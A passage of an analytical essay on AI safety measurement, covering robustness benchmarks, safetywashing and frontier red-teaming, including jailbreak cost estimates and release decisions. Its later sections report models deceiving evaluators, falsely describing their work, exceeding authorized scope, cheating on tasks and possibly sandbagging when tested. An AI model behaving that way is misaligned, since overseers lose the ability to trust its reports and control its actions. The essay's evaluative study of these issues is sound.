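and a black swan occurs when Δ is large. Suppose a safe road earns a driver 10 per trip. A faster road earns 12 on 99 trips out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other, but the driver believes that it always earns 12. The driver takes the faster road, which is really worth 11.88 − 10 = 1.88, so the gap is 10 − 1.88 = 8.12.

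Jin and Lee also gave a lower bound for the gap. The driver overrates the faster road by 12 − 1.88 = 10.12, thinks it is better than the safe road by 2, and judges the safe road correctly, an error of 0. The gap must then be at least 10.12 − 2 − 0 = 8.12, which is the exact gap in this case. More experience of ordinary trips does not help as long as the driver still treats the crash as impossible.

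This definition of a black swan produces both false positives and false negatives. If the faster road earned only 1.88 on every trip because of a toll the driver had overlooked, the gap would still be 8.12, although nothing rare or extreme had happened. If the loss of 1,000 came once in 100 million trips, the faster road would be the better choice on average and the gap would be zero, but the crash would still surprise everyone. Because the definition rests on expected value, it has the same weakness that critics see in average-case performance.

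Jin and Lee call black swans inevitable in complex systems. Their theorem shows that a harmful misperception is possible in any world with at least three states and two steps. To conclude that one is inevitable, they have to add the empirical claim that real people and developers misjudge rare events, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Can a benchmark contain a black swan?

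Lee and colleagues represent a state that nobody has imagined by adding it to the decision-maker's model with probability zero, so that it does not affect any decision. An analyst can do this on paper, but the decision-maker cannot, because adding the state requires thinking of it first. Benchmarks have the same problem. A driving test that includes a flash flood may present the system with an event it is unprepared for, but the test's designers have already expected a flood. Jin and Lee accept that many black swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them, and they aim to convert as many as possible.

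Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to simulate the structure of tail events offers a reply to this objection. A tester doesn't have to predict the next market crash to create a feedback loop or a permanent shock and measure whether a system notices, limits the damage and recovers. Such tests are worth building if the shocks stay unfamiliar, because agents can overfit to the details of particular catastrophes, as Amodei and colleagues had already warned. Even with fresh shocks, the tests can reveal weaknesses but cannot bound the failure rate, because nobody knows how often real surprises resemble the simulated ones.

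Jin and Lee want testing to continue throughout a system's use, so that the system becomes "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that improve under stress. They propose that developers run the tests in simulation or on a small scale, where the system can recover from its failures, to answer the objection that safety calls for caution rather than experiments. That restriction is sensible, but it means the system is never tested on an irreversible disaster at full scale and has to generalize from smaller failures.

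The US National Science Foundation has since supported research in this area through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Benchmarks, however, still concentrate on familiar risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) classified 210 AI safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. Only 33 addressed risks that people anticipate but do not yet understand, and two addressed unknown unknowns. Another five covered phenomena that researchers have documented but safety evaluators largely overlook, such as distribution shift. Tests for unknown unknowns may be scarce partly because they are hard to write. That explanation applies less well to distribution shift, because robustness researchers already have datasets and measures that safety evaluators could use.

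## How robustness tests became leaderboards after 2019

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published many of the datasets that became standard tests of robustness, several of them with public rankings of models. A ranking requires one number per model, so somebody has to decide how to combine results from many conditions.

### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, one of the best-known tests that report an average. Thomas Dietterich later said that machine learning focuses on average-case accuracy. ImageNet-C contains 75 damaged versions of each ImageNet validation image, made with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on these corruptions and supplied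 four others for tuning.

Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. To make the corruptions comparable, the score divides each model's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over five severities)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

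Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 80 percent of foggy images. Classifier A gets every foggy image wrong, so its corruption error for fog is 100/80, or 125 percent. Classifier B has a corruption error of 65 percent for fog, so it gets 52 percent of foggy images wrong.

| | Fog | Each of the other 14 corruptions | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 125 | 60 | 64.3 |
| Classifier B | 65 | 65 | 65.0 |

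Classifier A ranks higher, although it is useless in fog. In a milder case from the published results, SqueezeNet, a compact network, made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged images and had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 104.4. Its corruption error was 134 for JPEG compression and no higher than 109 for any other corruption. Without JPEG compression, its average would have been about 102, so the one bad result raised the score by only about two points.

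Hendrycks and Dietterich said they were measuring average-case performance, not the worst case that an attacker looks for. Their formal definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but the mCE weights all 15 equally.

They also proposed a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error rate on undamaged images before comparing it with AlexNet. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It made fewer errors on damaged images, but its accuracy fell slightly more than AlexNet's. Some newer designs improved on both measures, including ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

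### WILDS, DomainBed and RobustBench

Artificial damage is easy to apply to any image, but a model that withstands it may still fail on images from a new hospital. For *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to assemble ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. In one, a model learns to find tumors in tissue images from some hospitals and is tested on images from another. A model trained in the ordinary way was 93.2 percent accurate on images from the familiar hospitals and 70.3 percent accurate on those from the new one.

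Four of the ten datasets keep a score from the bad end of the distribution:

| Task | Score | Comparison score | Score under the WILDS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Poverty from satellite images | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
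| Product reviews | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |

For toxic comments, the comparison score is the model's average accuracy, so the 36-point gap directly measures what the average leaves out. The 10th percentile is a weaker safeguard because, like any quantile, it doesn't measure how far results fall below it.

WILDS cannot measure how often real shifts lower performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They left out several datasets that did not meet this standard, including one on recognizing objects from a car in different locations. They also tested three specialized training methods. Group DRO, which trains for the group with the worst performance, raised accuracy on the toxic-comment dataset from 56.0 to 70.0 percent but did no better than ordinary training on the other nine datasets.

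*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had reached a similar result a few months earlier. Researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalization, in which a model learns from several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and is then tested on a kind it has never seen. Each team had used its own networks, datasets and way of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, and trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets.

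Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 for the best specialized method and 65.5 for Group DRO. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed the strength of ordinary training to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning, but did not claim that it was unbeatable. Earlier papers had often compared a new method with a weak baseline, and some did not explain how the settings were chosen, so the test data may have influenced the choice.

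DomainBed averages accuracy across domains, which can hide a severe failure in one of them. One of its datasets, Colored MNIST, asks a model to sort handwritten digits into two classes. The color of a digit matches its class 90 percent of the time in one domain, 80 percent in another and only 10 percent in the third. Models given ordinary training scored roughly 72, 73 and 10 percent in these domains. In the third, the model had relied on color and was wrong nine times out of ten, but the average of 52 percent is close to what random guessing would score.

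*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers by their resistance to deliberate attack. It runs four standard attacks in sequence, together known as AutoAttack, and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. If each attack fooled an otherwise perfect model on a different tenth of the images, its accuracy would average 90 percent across the attacks, but RobustBench would report 60 percent. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to attack each ranked model with methods designed for it, and publish the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained.

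RobustBench excludes three types of defense, including any that gives random answers, to keep the standard attacks reliable. The best model for small color images kept 66.56 percent accuracy under attack in a 2021 version of the ranking, and the best result of 2024 was about 74 percent. RobustBench also ranks models by average accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions.

| Test | How it combines results | Worst-case element |
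|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Average over 15 corruptions | None |
| DomainBed | Average over domains | None |
| WILDS | Separate score for each dataset | Worst group or low percentile in four of ten |
| RobustBench, attacks | Share of images that survive every attack | Worst attack on each image |
| RobustBench, corruptions | Average over types and severities | None |

Anyone who ranks the safeguards of language models faces the same choice between the average attack and the worst one.

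*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objected that the standard attacks alter images so heavily that simple software detects nearly all of them and would therefore stop them in practice. The objection does not hold if the attacker adapts to the detector.

### Effective robustness and accuracy on the line

A model may do better on a shifted test simply because it is more accurate everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and fitted a curve, β, that predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on a shifted test from its accuracy on the standard one. Effective robustness is the accuracy beyond that prediction:

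effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

If ordinary models with 80 percent accuracy on the standard test score 68 percent on the shifted one, a model that scores 80 and 71 has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points. A model that scores 85 and 71 may have none.

The curve explained almost all the variation among ordinary models on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Most methods for improving robustness did not lift a model above the curve. Across the models with special training, effective robustness to natural shift on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. There were exceptions on other tests. A method that trains on artificially altered images gained 11.2 points of effective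 robustness on artistic renderings of familiar objects.

Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the predicted 8.6. Another model that used the same images had slightly negative effective robustness.

Effective robustness can also be misleading. Taori and colleagues tested models on video, scoring them on the worst frame in each group of nearby frames that look alike to people. On one such dataset, models trained against attackers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among networks of one common design, this training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models were above the curve only because they lost even more accuracy on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore recommended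 also checking whether a method raises accuracy on the shifted data.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same strong relation between standard and shifted accuracy on satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data. It held across different network designs, amounts of data and lengths of training, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for the tumor images in WILDS.

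The relation between accuracy on the standard and shifted tests is close to a straight line when both axes show the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If the line has a slope of 1, the shift multiplies every model's odds of an error by the same factor. A shift that doubles those odds lowers accuracy from 80 to 66.7 percent, or from 99 to 98.0 percent. Models that improve on the standard test then also improve on the shifted one, but a very accurate model still makes about twice as many errors after the shift.

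Later work showed that the line depends on the data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse the relation, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse after a shift. In 2025, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued that most popular benchmarks show the line because the misleading patterns that models learn still hold after the shift. Where those patterns fail, as in the third domain of Colored MNIST, an ordinarily trained model can do very badly. If they are right, DomainBed's tie between ordinary and specialized training reflects its datasets as much as the methods.

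### What the leaderboards measure

On one reading, leaderboards turned tail performance into another average to optimize. Their designers took conditions that people associate with unusual failures, such as fog or an unfamiliar hospital, collected thousands of examples and reported the mean score. A developer can move up such a ranking without improving a model's performance in its worst condition, as the example of the two classifiers shows. None of the four projects scores errors by the harm they would cause.

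The other reading is that leaderboards made robustness measurable and showed that general progress improves it. Before common tests existed, researchers could publish a specialized method without learning that a well-tuned ordinary model did just as well. The accuracy line also suggests that anyone who wants fewer errors in a new hospital should start by training a better model.

The evidence for the second reading is good, but it concerns common failures. Most models in these studies misclassified between a few percent and more than half of the shifted images. By the 3/n rule, ImageNetV2's 10,000 images provide little information about failures a thousand times rarer, and nobody has shown that the line extends to failures that rare. The first reading is also too broad, because RobustBench's main ranking and part of WILDS score bad cases separately.

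### "Safetywashing"

If general progress improves a robustness score, a company can present a larger model as a safety advance. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used their title's word for this practice and measured which benchmarks allow it. For language models, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put all the tests on the same scale.
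2. They found the single weighted combination of tests that accounts for the most variation among the models, which statisticians call the first principal component. It explained about 71 percent of the variation and served as each model's capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score. They treated correlations below 40 percent as low. By comparison, the 12 capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

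| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Language: reasoning questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Language: altered text, two versions | 65.5% and 45.8% |
| Language: attempts to get past safeguards, three tests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Images: natural photographs chosen to fool an older model | 97.9% |
| Images: small changes made by an attacker | −41.8% |
| Calibration by Brier score, language and images | 95.5% and 98.5% |
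| Calibration by root-mean-square error, language and images | 20.1% and 15.2% |

Scores on tests with a fixed set of difficult examples mostly rose with general capability, but robustness to attacks that search for a particular model's weaknesses, or try to get past its safeguards, did not. Taori and colleagues had noticed something similar with the natural photographs in the table, which another team had selected because one network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on these photographs.

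Calibration error and the Brier score differ because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence is equally well calibrated, but it gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

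Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mainly tracked capability. They recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve. They also noted that early research on corrupted images used measures that control for general accuracy, such as relative mCE, and that later work moved away from them. The senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had created ImageNet-C with Dietterich.

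A property can matter even when its benchmark scores correlate highly with general capability. A car that hits fewer pedestrians because its classifier is more accurate is still safer. The correlation shows only that the benchmark cannot distinguish safety work from general improvement. Because it compares rankings, it does not show how many errors remain. It also depends on the models tested, most of which were far weaker than those of 2026.

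In 2025, Ren and other researchers followed their own recommendation with MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy. It compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

### Have web-scale data made the shifts familiar?

By the time "Safetywashing" appeared, several of the image tests were close to saturation. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. It matched an older network's 76.2 percent on ImageNet but scored 88.9 percent on artistic renderings, where the older network scored 37.7 percent. A year later, Google's CoCa scored 96.5 percent on the renderings and 90.2 percent on the photographs selected to fool ResNet-50.

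WILDS proved harder. In 2022, Sachin Goyal and colleagues adapted CLIP to its wildlife photographs and raised the score on new cameras from 31 to about 46. But the same model scored about 60 on cameras seen in training, so the gap between the two groups of cameras had narrowed only from 16 points to about 14.

CLIP scored far above Taori and colleagues' curve, but the curve is a fair baseline only if ImageNet represents a model's training data. CLIP was trained on 400 million web images, which probably include many drawings, sculptures and blurred photographs. If so, tests made of such images are not a shift from its training data. In 2023, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues recalculated effective robustness with standard tests that covered both ImageNet and web images, and most of the advantage of models like CLIP disappeared.

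Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the explanation by removing training data. They first removed web images that closely resembled the test images, and a CLIP model trained on the rest still did well overall. In a study published in 2025, they removed whole styles instead, so that a model trained only on natural photographs had to recognize renderings. Performance fell considerably, and they concluded that web-scale training had largely created an illusion of generalization to new domains. The two results are compatible because the model needed examples of the test images' style but not near-copies of the images.

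Also in 2025, Fanfei Li and colleagues argued that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are now familiar to models trained on web images, which already include blur and JPEG compression. They proposed a replacement, LAION-C, with six artificial distortions designed to be rare even on the web. Many current models found these difficult, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. That success is weak evidence about how the same models would do in an unfamiliar hospital, because artificial tests had poorly predicted performance on natural shifts.

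## Red-teaming at frontier laboratories since 2022

A red team searches for inputs or situations that make one particular system fail and follows up on whatever works, whereas leaderboards usually give every model the same test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the 1960s the US military was using the name for staff who modeled the behavior of the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice. Since 2022, the companies that build the most capable language models have made it a routine part of testing before release.

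### How the search works

Details differ between companies, but a typical exercise has six steps:

1. The developer chooses which harms to look for, such as insults, leaked personal data or help with weapons.
2. It recruits testers, who may be subject experts, paid members of the public or other language models.
3. The testers search for inputs that draw a harmful response.
4. People or an automated classifier grade the responses.
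5. The developer tries to fix the failures through further training, filters or limits on who may use the model.
6. The testers try again.

OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026, first by repeating the attacks that had worked in earlier testing periods and then by running new rounds of automated red-teaming. Repeating old attacks checks only whether known weaknesses stay fixed, so finding new ones depends on the new rounds.

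### Crowdworkers against twelve assistants

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic, which paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances to catch a failure and produced data for training a second model to score harmlessness. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

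The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), each in four versions. The plain version received one sample conversation as a guide, and the prompted version received 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The "rejection sampling" version generated 16 responses and showed the workers the two with the best harmlessness scores. The last version was trained to maximize those scores through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

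Ganguli and colleagues scored each conversation by its most harmful response, then averaged the scores. By this measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while size made little difference for the other model types. Models with rejection sampling resisted attacks well at every size, though partly by evading questions. Prompting a model with 14 sample conversations gave no clear protection, although the same group had earlier found this effective on a fixed set of test prompts. The earlier test had therefore overstated how well this safeguard protects against people who adapt their attacks.

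The finding about RLHF is less certain, because the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with model size. The RLHF models were also trained to improve the same score that was used to measure their success, so some improvement on it was expected. Even the best versions gave many harmful responses.

People disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure.

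The large number of attacks also made coverage look broader than it was. About 80 percent came from roughly 50 workers, some of whom repeatedly filled in a template to earn more per hour. Nobody tried to get harmful code, although the models' training data included code. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found a successful type of attack that does not appear in the published data. Ganguli and colleagues called their data incomplete because the space of possible harms is unknown and unbounded.

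### A language model as the attacker

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind automated the search for questions that draw offensive replies from a chatbot. One language model wrote the questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. Of 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7 percent) drew an offensive reply.

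They then used reinforcement learning to make the attacking model better at its job. Its objective was, in effect,

(1 − α) × average harm score − α × divergence from the original question writer

The second term keeps the questions varied and natural. With α at 0.3, the chatbot gave offensive replies more than 40 percent of the time, but the attacker had settled on one pattern that worked, and 78 percent of its questions contained the same word. With α at 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human adversaries.

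The same chatbot thus had a failure rate of 3.7 percent or of more than 40 percent, depending on who wrote the questions. Neither figure is an estimate of how often it would offend ordinary users, who ask a different mix of questions from either set. People and machines also wrote different kinds of questions. Of the human adversaries' questions, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of the first batch of machine-written questions and at most 19 percent after reinforcement learning.

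### From experiment to rule

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document on the model's risks and tests. More than 50 outside experts took part in the testing. Feffer and colleagues found two cases in which red-teaming lasted six to seven months before release, and GPT-4 was one of them.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House internal and external testing of their models before release. In August, 2,244 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), this was the largest such exercise up to then, and less than a year earlier few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background had heard of red-teaming. Participants at live events got a single task of less than an hour. Feffer and colleagues observed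 that people with so little time concentrate on failures that are easy to produce, so harms that are harder to produce may go untested.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition did not specify which flaws matter, who should look for them or what should happen after they are found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

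Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and its staff test models with the companies' cooperation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that his team had broken the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, though doing so had become much harder. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

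European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to conduct adversarial testing. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 describes how to comply, which generally includes involving independent outside evaluators. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers open tools for producing evidence under the code.

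Red-teaming has also spread from models to finished products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft imitates real attacks on whole systems, and it acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work.

Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some outside testers get days instead of weeks with a model before release, and that larger tests are becoming too expensive to run. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

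### The price of an attack

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI began ranking models by the cost of bypassing their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports on several hundred thousand automated prompts requesting help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks. FAR.AI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find one.

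| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |

A failed search for attacks can put a lower limit on the cost of finding one that works. Suppose, as a simplification, that each attack costs $1 and the attacker picks attacks at random from a large collection, of which a share p would work. The expected cost of finding one that works is 1/p dollars. If 42,000 attacks all fail, then by the 3/n rule, with 95 percent confidence, p is below 1 in 14,000 and the expected cost is above $14,000.

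The limit applies only to that collection of attacks, and FAR.AI wrote that the result is "not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, deliberately held some attacks back, and found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models. An attack that works on 70 percent of requests does not count, because it falls below the threshold for "universal". $14,000 is also not much money for a government or an organized criminal group.

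FAR.AI's finding is compatible with Davies's record of breaking every model. Davies described work by specialists, some of it on earlier systems such as GPT-5, while FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on every model.

### The chance per attempt

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, had reports on 78 models by early December 2026. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards measure the chance that a single attempt breaks them. Another test measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In the table below, the column for 50 attempts is calculated by assuming that attempts are independent.

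| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Cheating, mean of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If attempts were independent, a 1.4 percent success rate against the best of these three models would give an attacker about a 50 percent chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse one request however often the attacker rephrases it and readily comply with another.

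In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8 percent broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people succeeded, with an average of about 133 breaks each. If every message had the same 2.8 percent chance of success, someone who sent 200 messages would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of failing every time. Either most of the unsuccessful participants gave up early or some attackers were far better than others. If some were far better, the average success rate per message badly understates what the best attackers can do.

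The mean over scenarios, like ImageNet-C's average over corruptions, can hide a concentrated failure. An agent that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8 percent, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

### Is this worst-case reasoning?

Red teams look for the worst responses, but they cannot try every input. If H(x) is the harm that follows from input x, then

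largest H(x) among the inputs tried ≤ largest H(x) among all inputs

The worst failure that red-teaming finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, as with attacks on image classifiers. A search that finds no failures leaves that bound at zero, where it started. Either way, the search gives no upper bound, which Wald's minimax rule and the certificates for image classifiers both require.

To bound the failure rate after a search that finds no failures, a tester has to know how the search covered the space of inputs. Perez and colleagues therefore claimed only that a run without failures is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". If all 500,000 of their questions had drawn harmless replies, they could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate for questions from that source was below about six in a million. The bound would not have applied to their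 improved attacker, which drew questions from another source.

The grader matters too. If a classifier catches only a share s of the harmful replies, the chance of a recorded failure is s × p instead of p, so n clean trials show only that

p < 3/(s × n)

If a classifier misses half of the failures in 10,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. If the classifier misses one kind of harm entirely, the trials provide no upper bound on the rate of that harm.

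Developers can measure coverage for failures they already know about. Business Standard reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described tests of its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents. The share of such incidents that a monitor catches is a meaningful detection rate, but it may not hold for new types of incident. Forecasting rarer failures from tests that found no failures requires further assumptions about the tail.

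A model might also behave differently because it recognizes a test. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-6 Astra's system card that this "evaluation awareness" limits what can be concluded from its test results. According to Transformer, the company also wrote that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it secretly underperformed on purpose. Running more tests does not solve this problem if the model can tell them from real use.

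Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra show how much results depend on the choice of tests. OpenAI found that Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulation. Both findings can be right, because a model may improve across a broad set of tasks but get worse in one dangerous setting.

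### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. They examined six exercises on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON. All six uncovered harmful behavior, but none led a developer to decide against releasing a model. Developers published specific examples of the failures for only half of the exercises, and outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

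"Red-Teaming for Generative AI" attributes part of red-teaming's weakness to who does the testing. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to sell the product. An outside team might recommend it but usually has no power to enforce the decision. The paper also surveys 104 research papers, of which 69 dealt only with harms whose definition is disputed, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms whose definition is agreed, such as leaks of private data. These categories don't measure severity, so the counts don't show how much of the work concerned catastrophes. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, discrimination and offensive language were among the most common targets, and terrorism was among the rarer ones.

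The six cases are weaker evidence about releases than they appear, because Feffer and colleagues found them through public reports, and a company that quietly drops a model may never publish the tests behind that decision. The researchers also credited red-teaming with finding failures that more systematic methods had missed. To improve red-teaming, they proposed a list of questions to settle before, during and after each exercise, including how much risk is acceptable.

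In a paper of November 13, 2026, Anthropic argued, according to Business Standard, that tests with a single prompt can miss failures that develop over a conversation, and that refusal rates reward the wrong behavior. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but might fail a person who needs help. Rejection sampling had shown the same weakness in 2022, when it scored well partly through evasion.

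Anthropic recommended testing models in simulated conversations, with another AI model playing the user, and failing any conversation that contains even one inappropriate response. Under this rule, a model whose responses each have an independent 1 percent chance of being inappropriate would fail about 18 percent of 20-response conversations. Anthropic also warned that AI graders may pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning. These recommendations would make the tests more realistic, but the tests would still cover only the conversations that the simulating model tends to produce.

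The laboratories reply that they do not rely on red-teaming alone. OpenAI and Google combine automated tests with expert review, and OpenAI calls the model's own alignment its main protection against misaligned behavior, with monitoring as an additional layer. This addresses the complaint that red-teaming is treated as a cure for everything, but leaves open whether a bad result would stop a release.

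### When a result stops a release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work. Mint reported that OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that avoided unauthorized actions.

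The decision is a clear counterexample to the pattern in Feffer and colleagues' six cases, though one case cannot show how often such decisions happen. The problem was apparently how often the model misbehaved, not a single worst case. GPT-6.1 Astra had *higher* levels of deception than its predecessor, so the predecessor had some too, and OpenAI had released it. In the remarks that the press quoted, Jain did not say what failure rate would have been acceptable.

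A test result can also change the terms of a release. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level on the company's cyber-risk scale. It still released the model in September, but initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers.

OpenAI planned to train the shelved model's base further with reinforcement learning to create new GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the release of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to November 17, about seven weeks after the news of the shelving.

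GPT-6.2 Astra's disclosed risk levels were no lower than those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists the model as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It was also OpenAI's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters.

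These levels describe what the model could do if it were misused or unrestrained. They do not measure false reports or unauthorized actions, the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Gray Swan's 0.8 percent cheating rate is more relevant and comes from outside OpenAI, but it covers ordinary tasks, and no comparable rate has been published for the shelved model. The rate therefore can't show how much OpenAI improved the model in those seven weeks.

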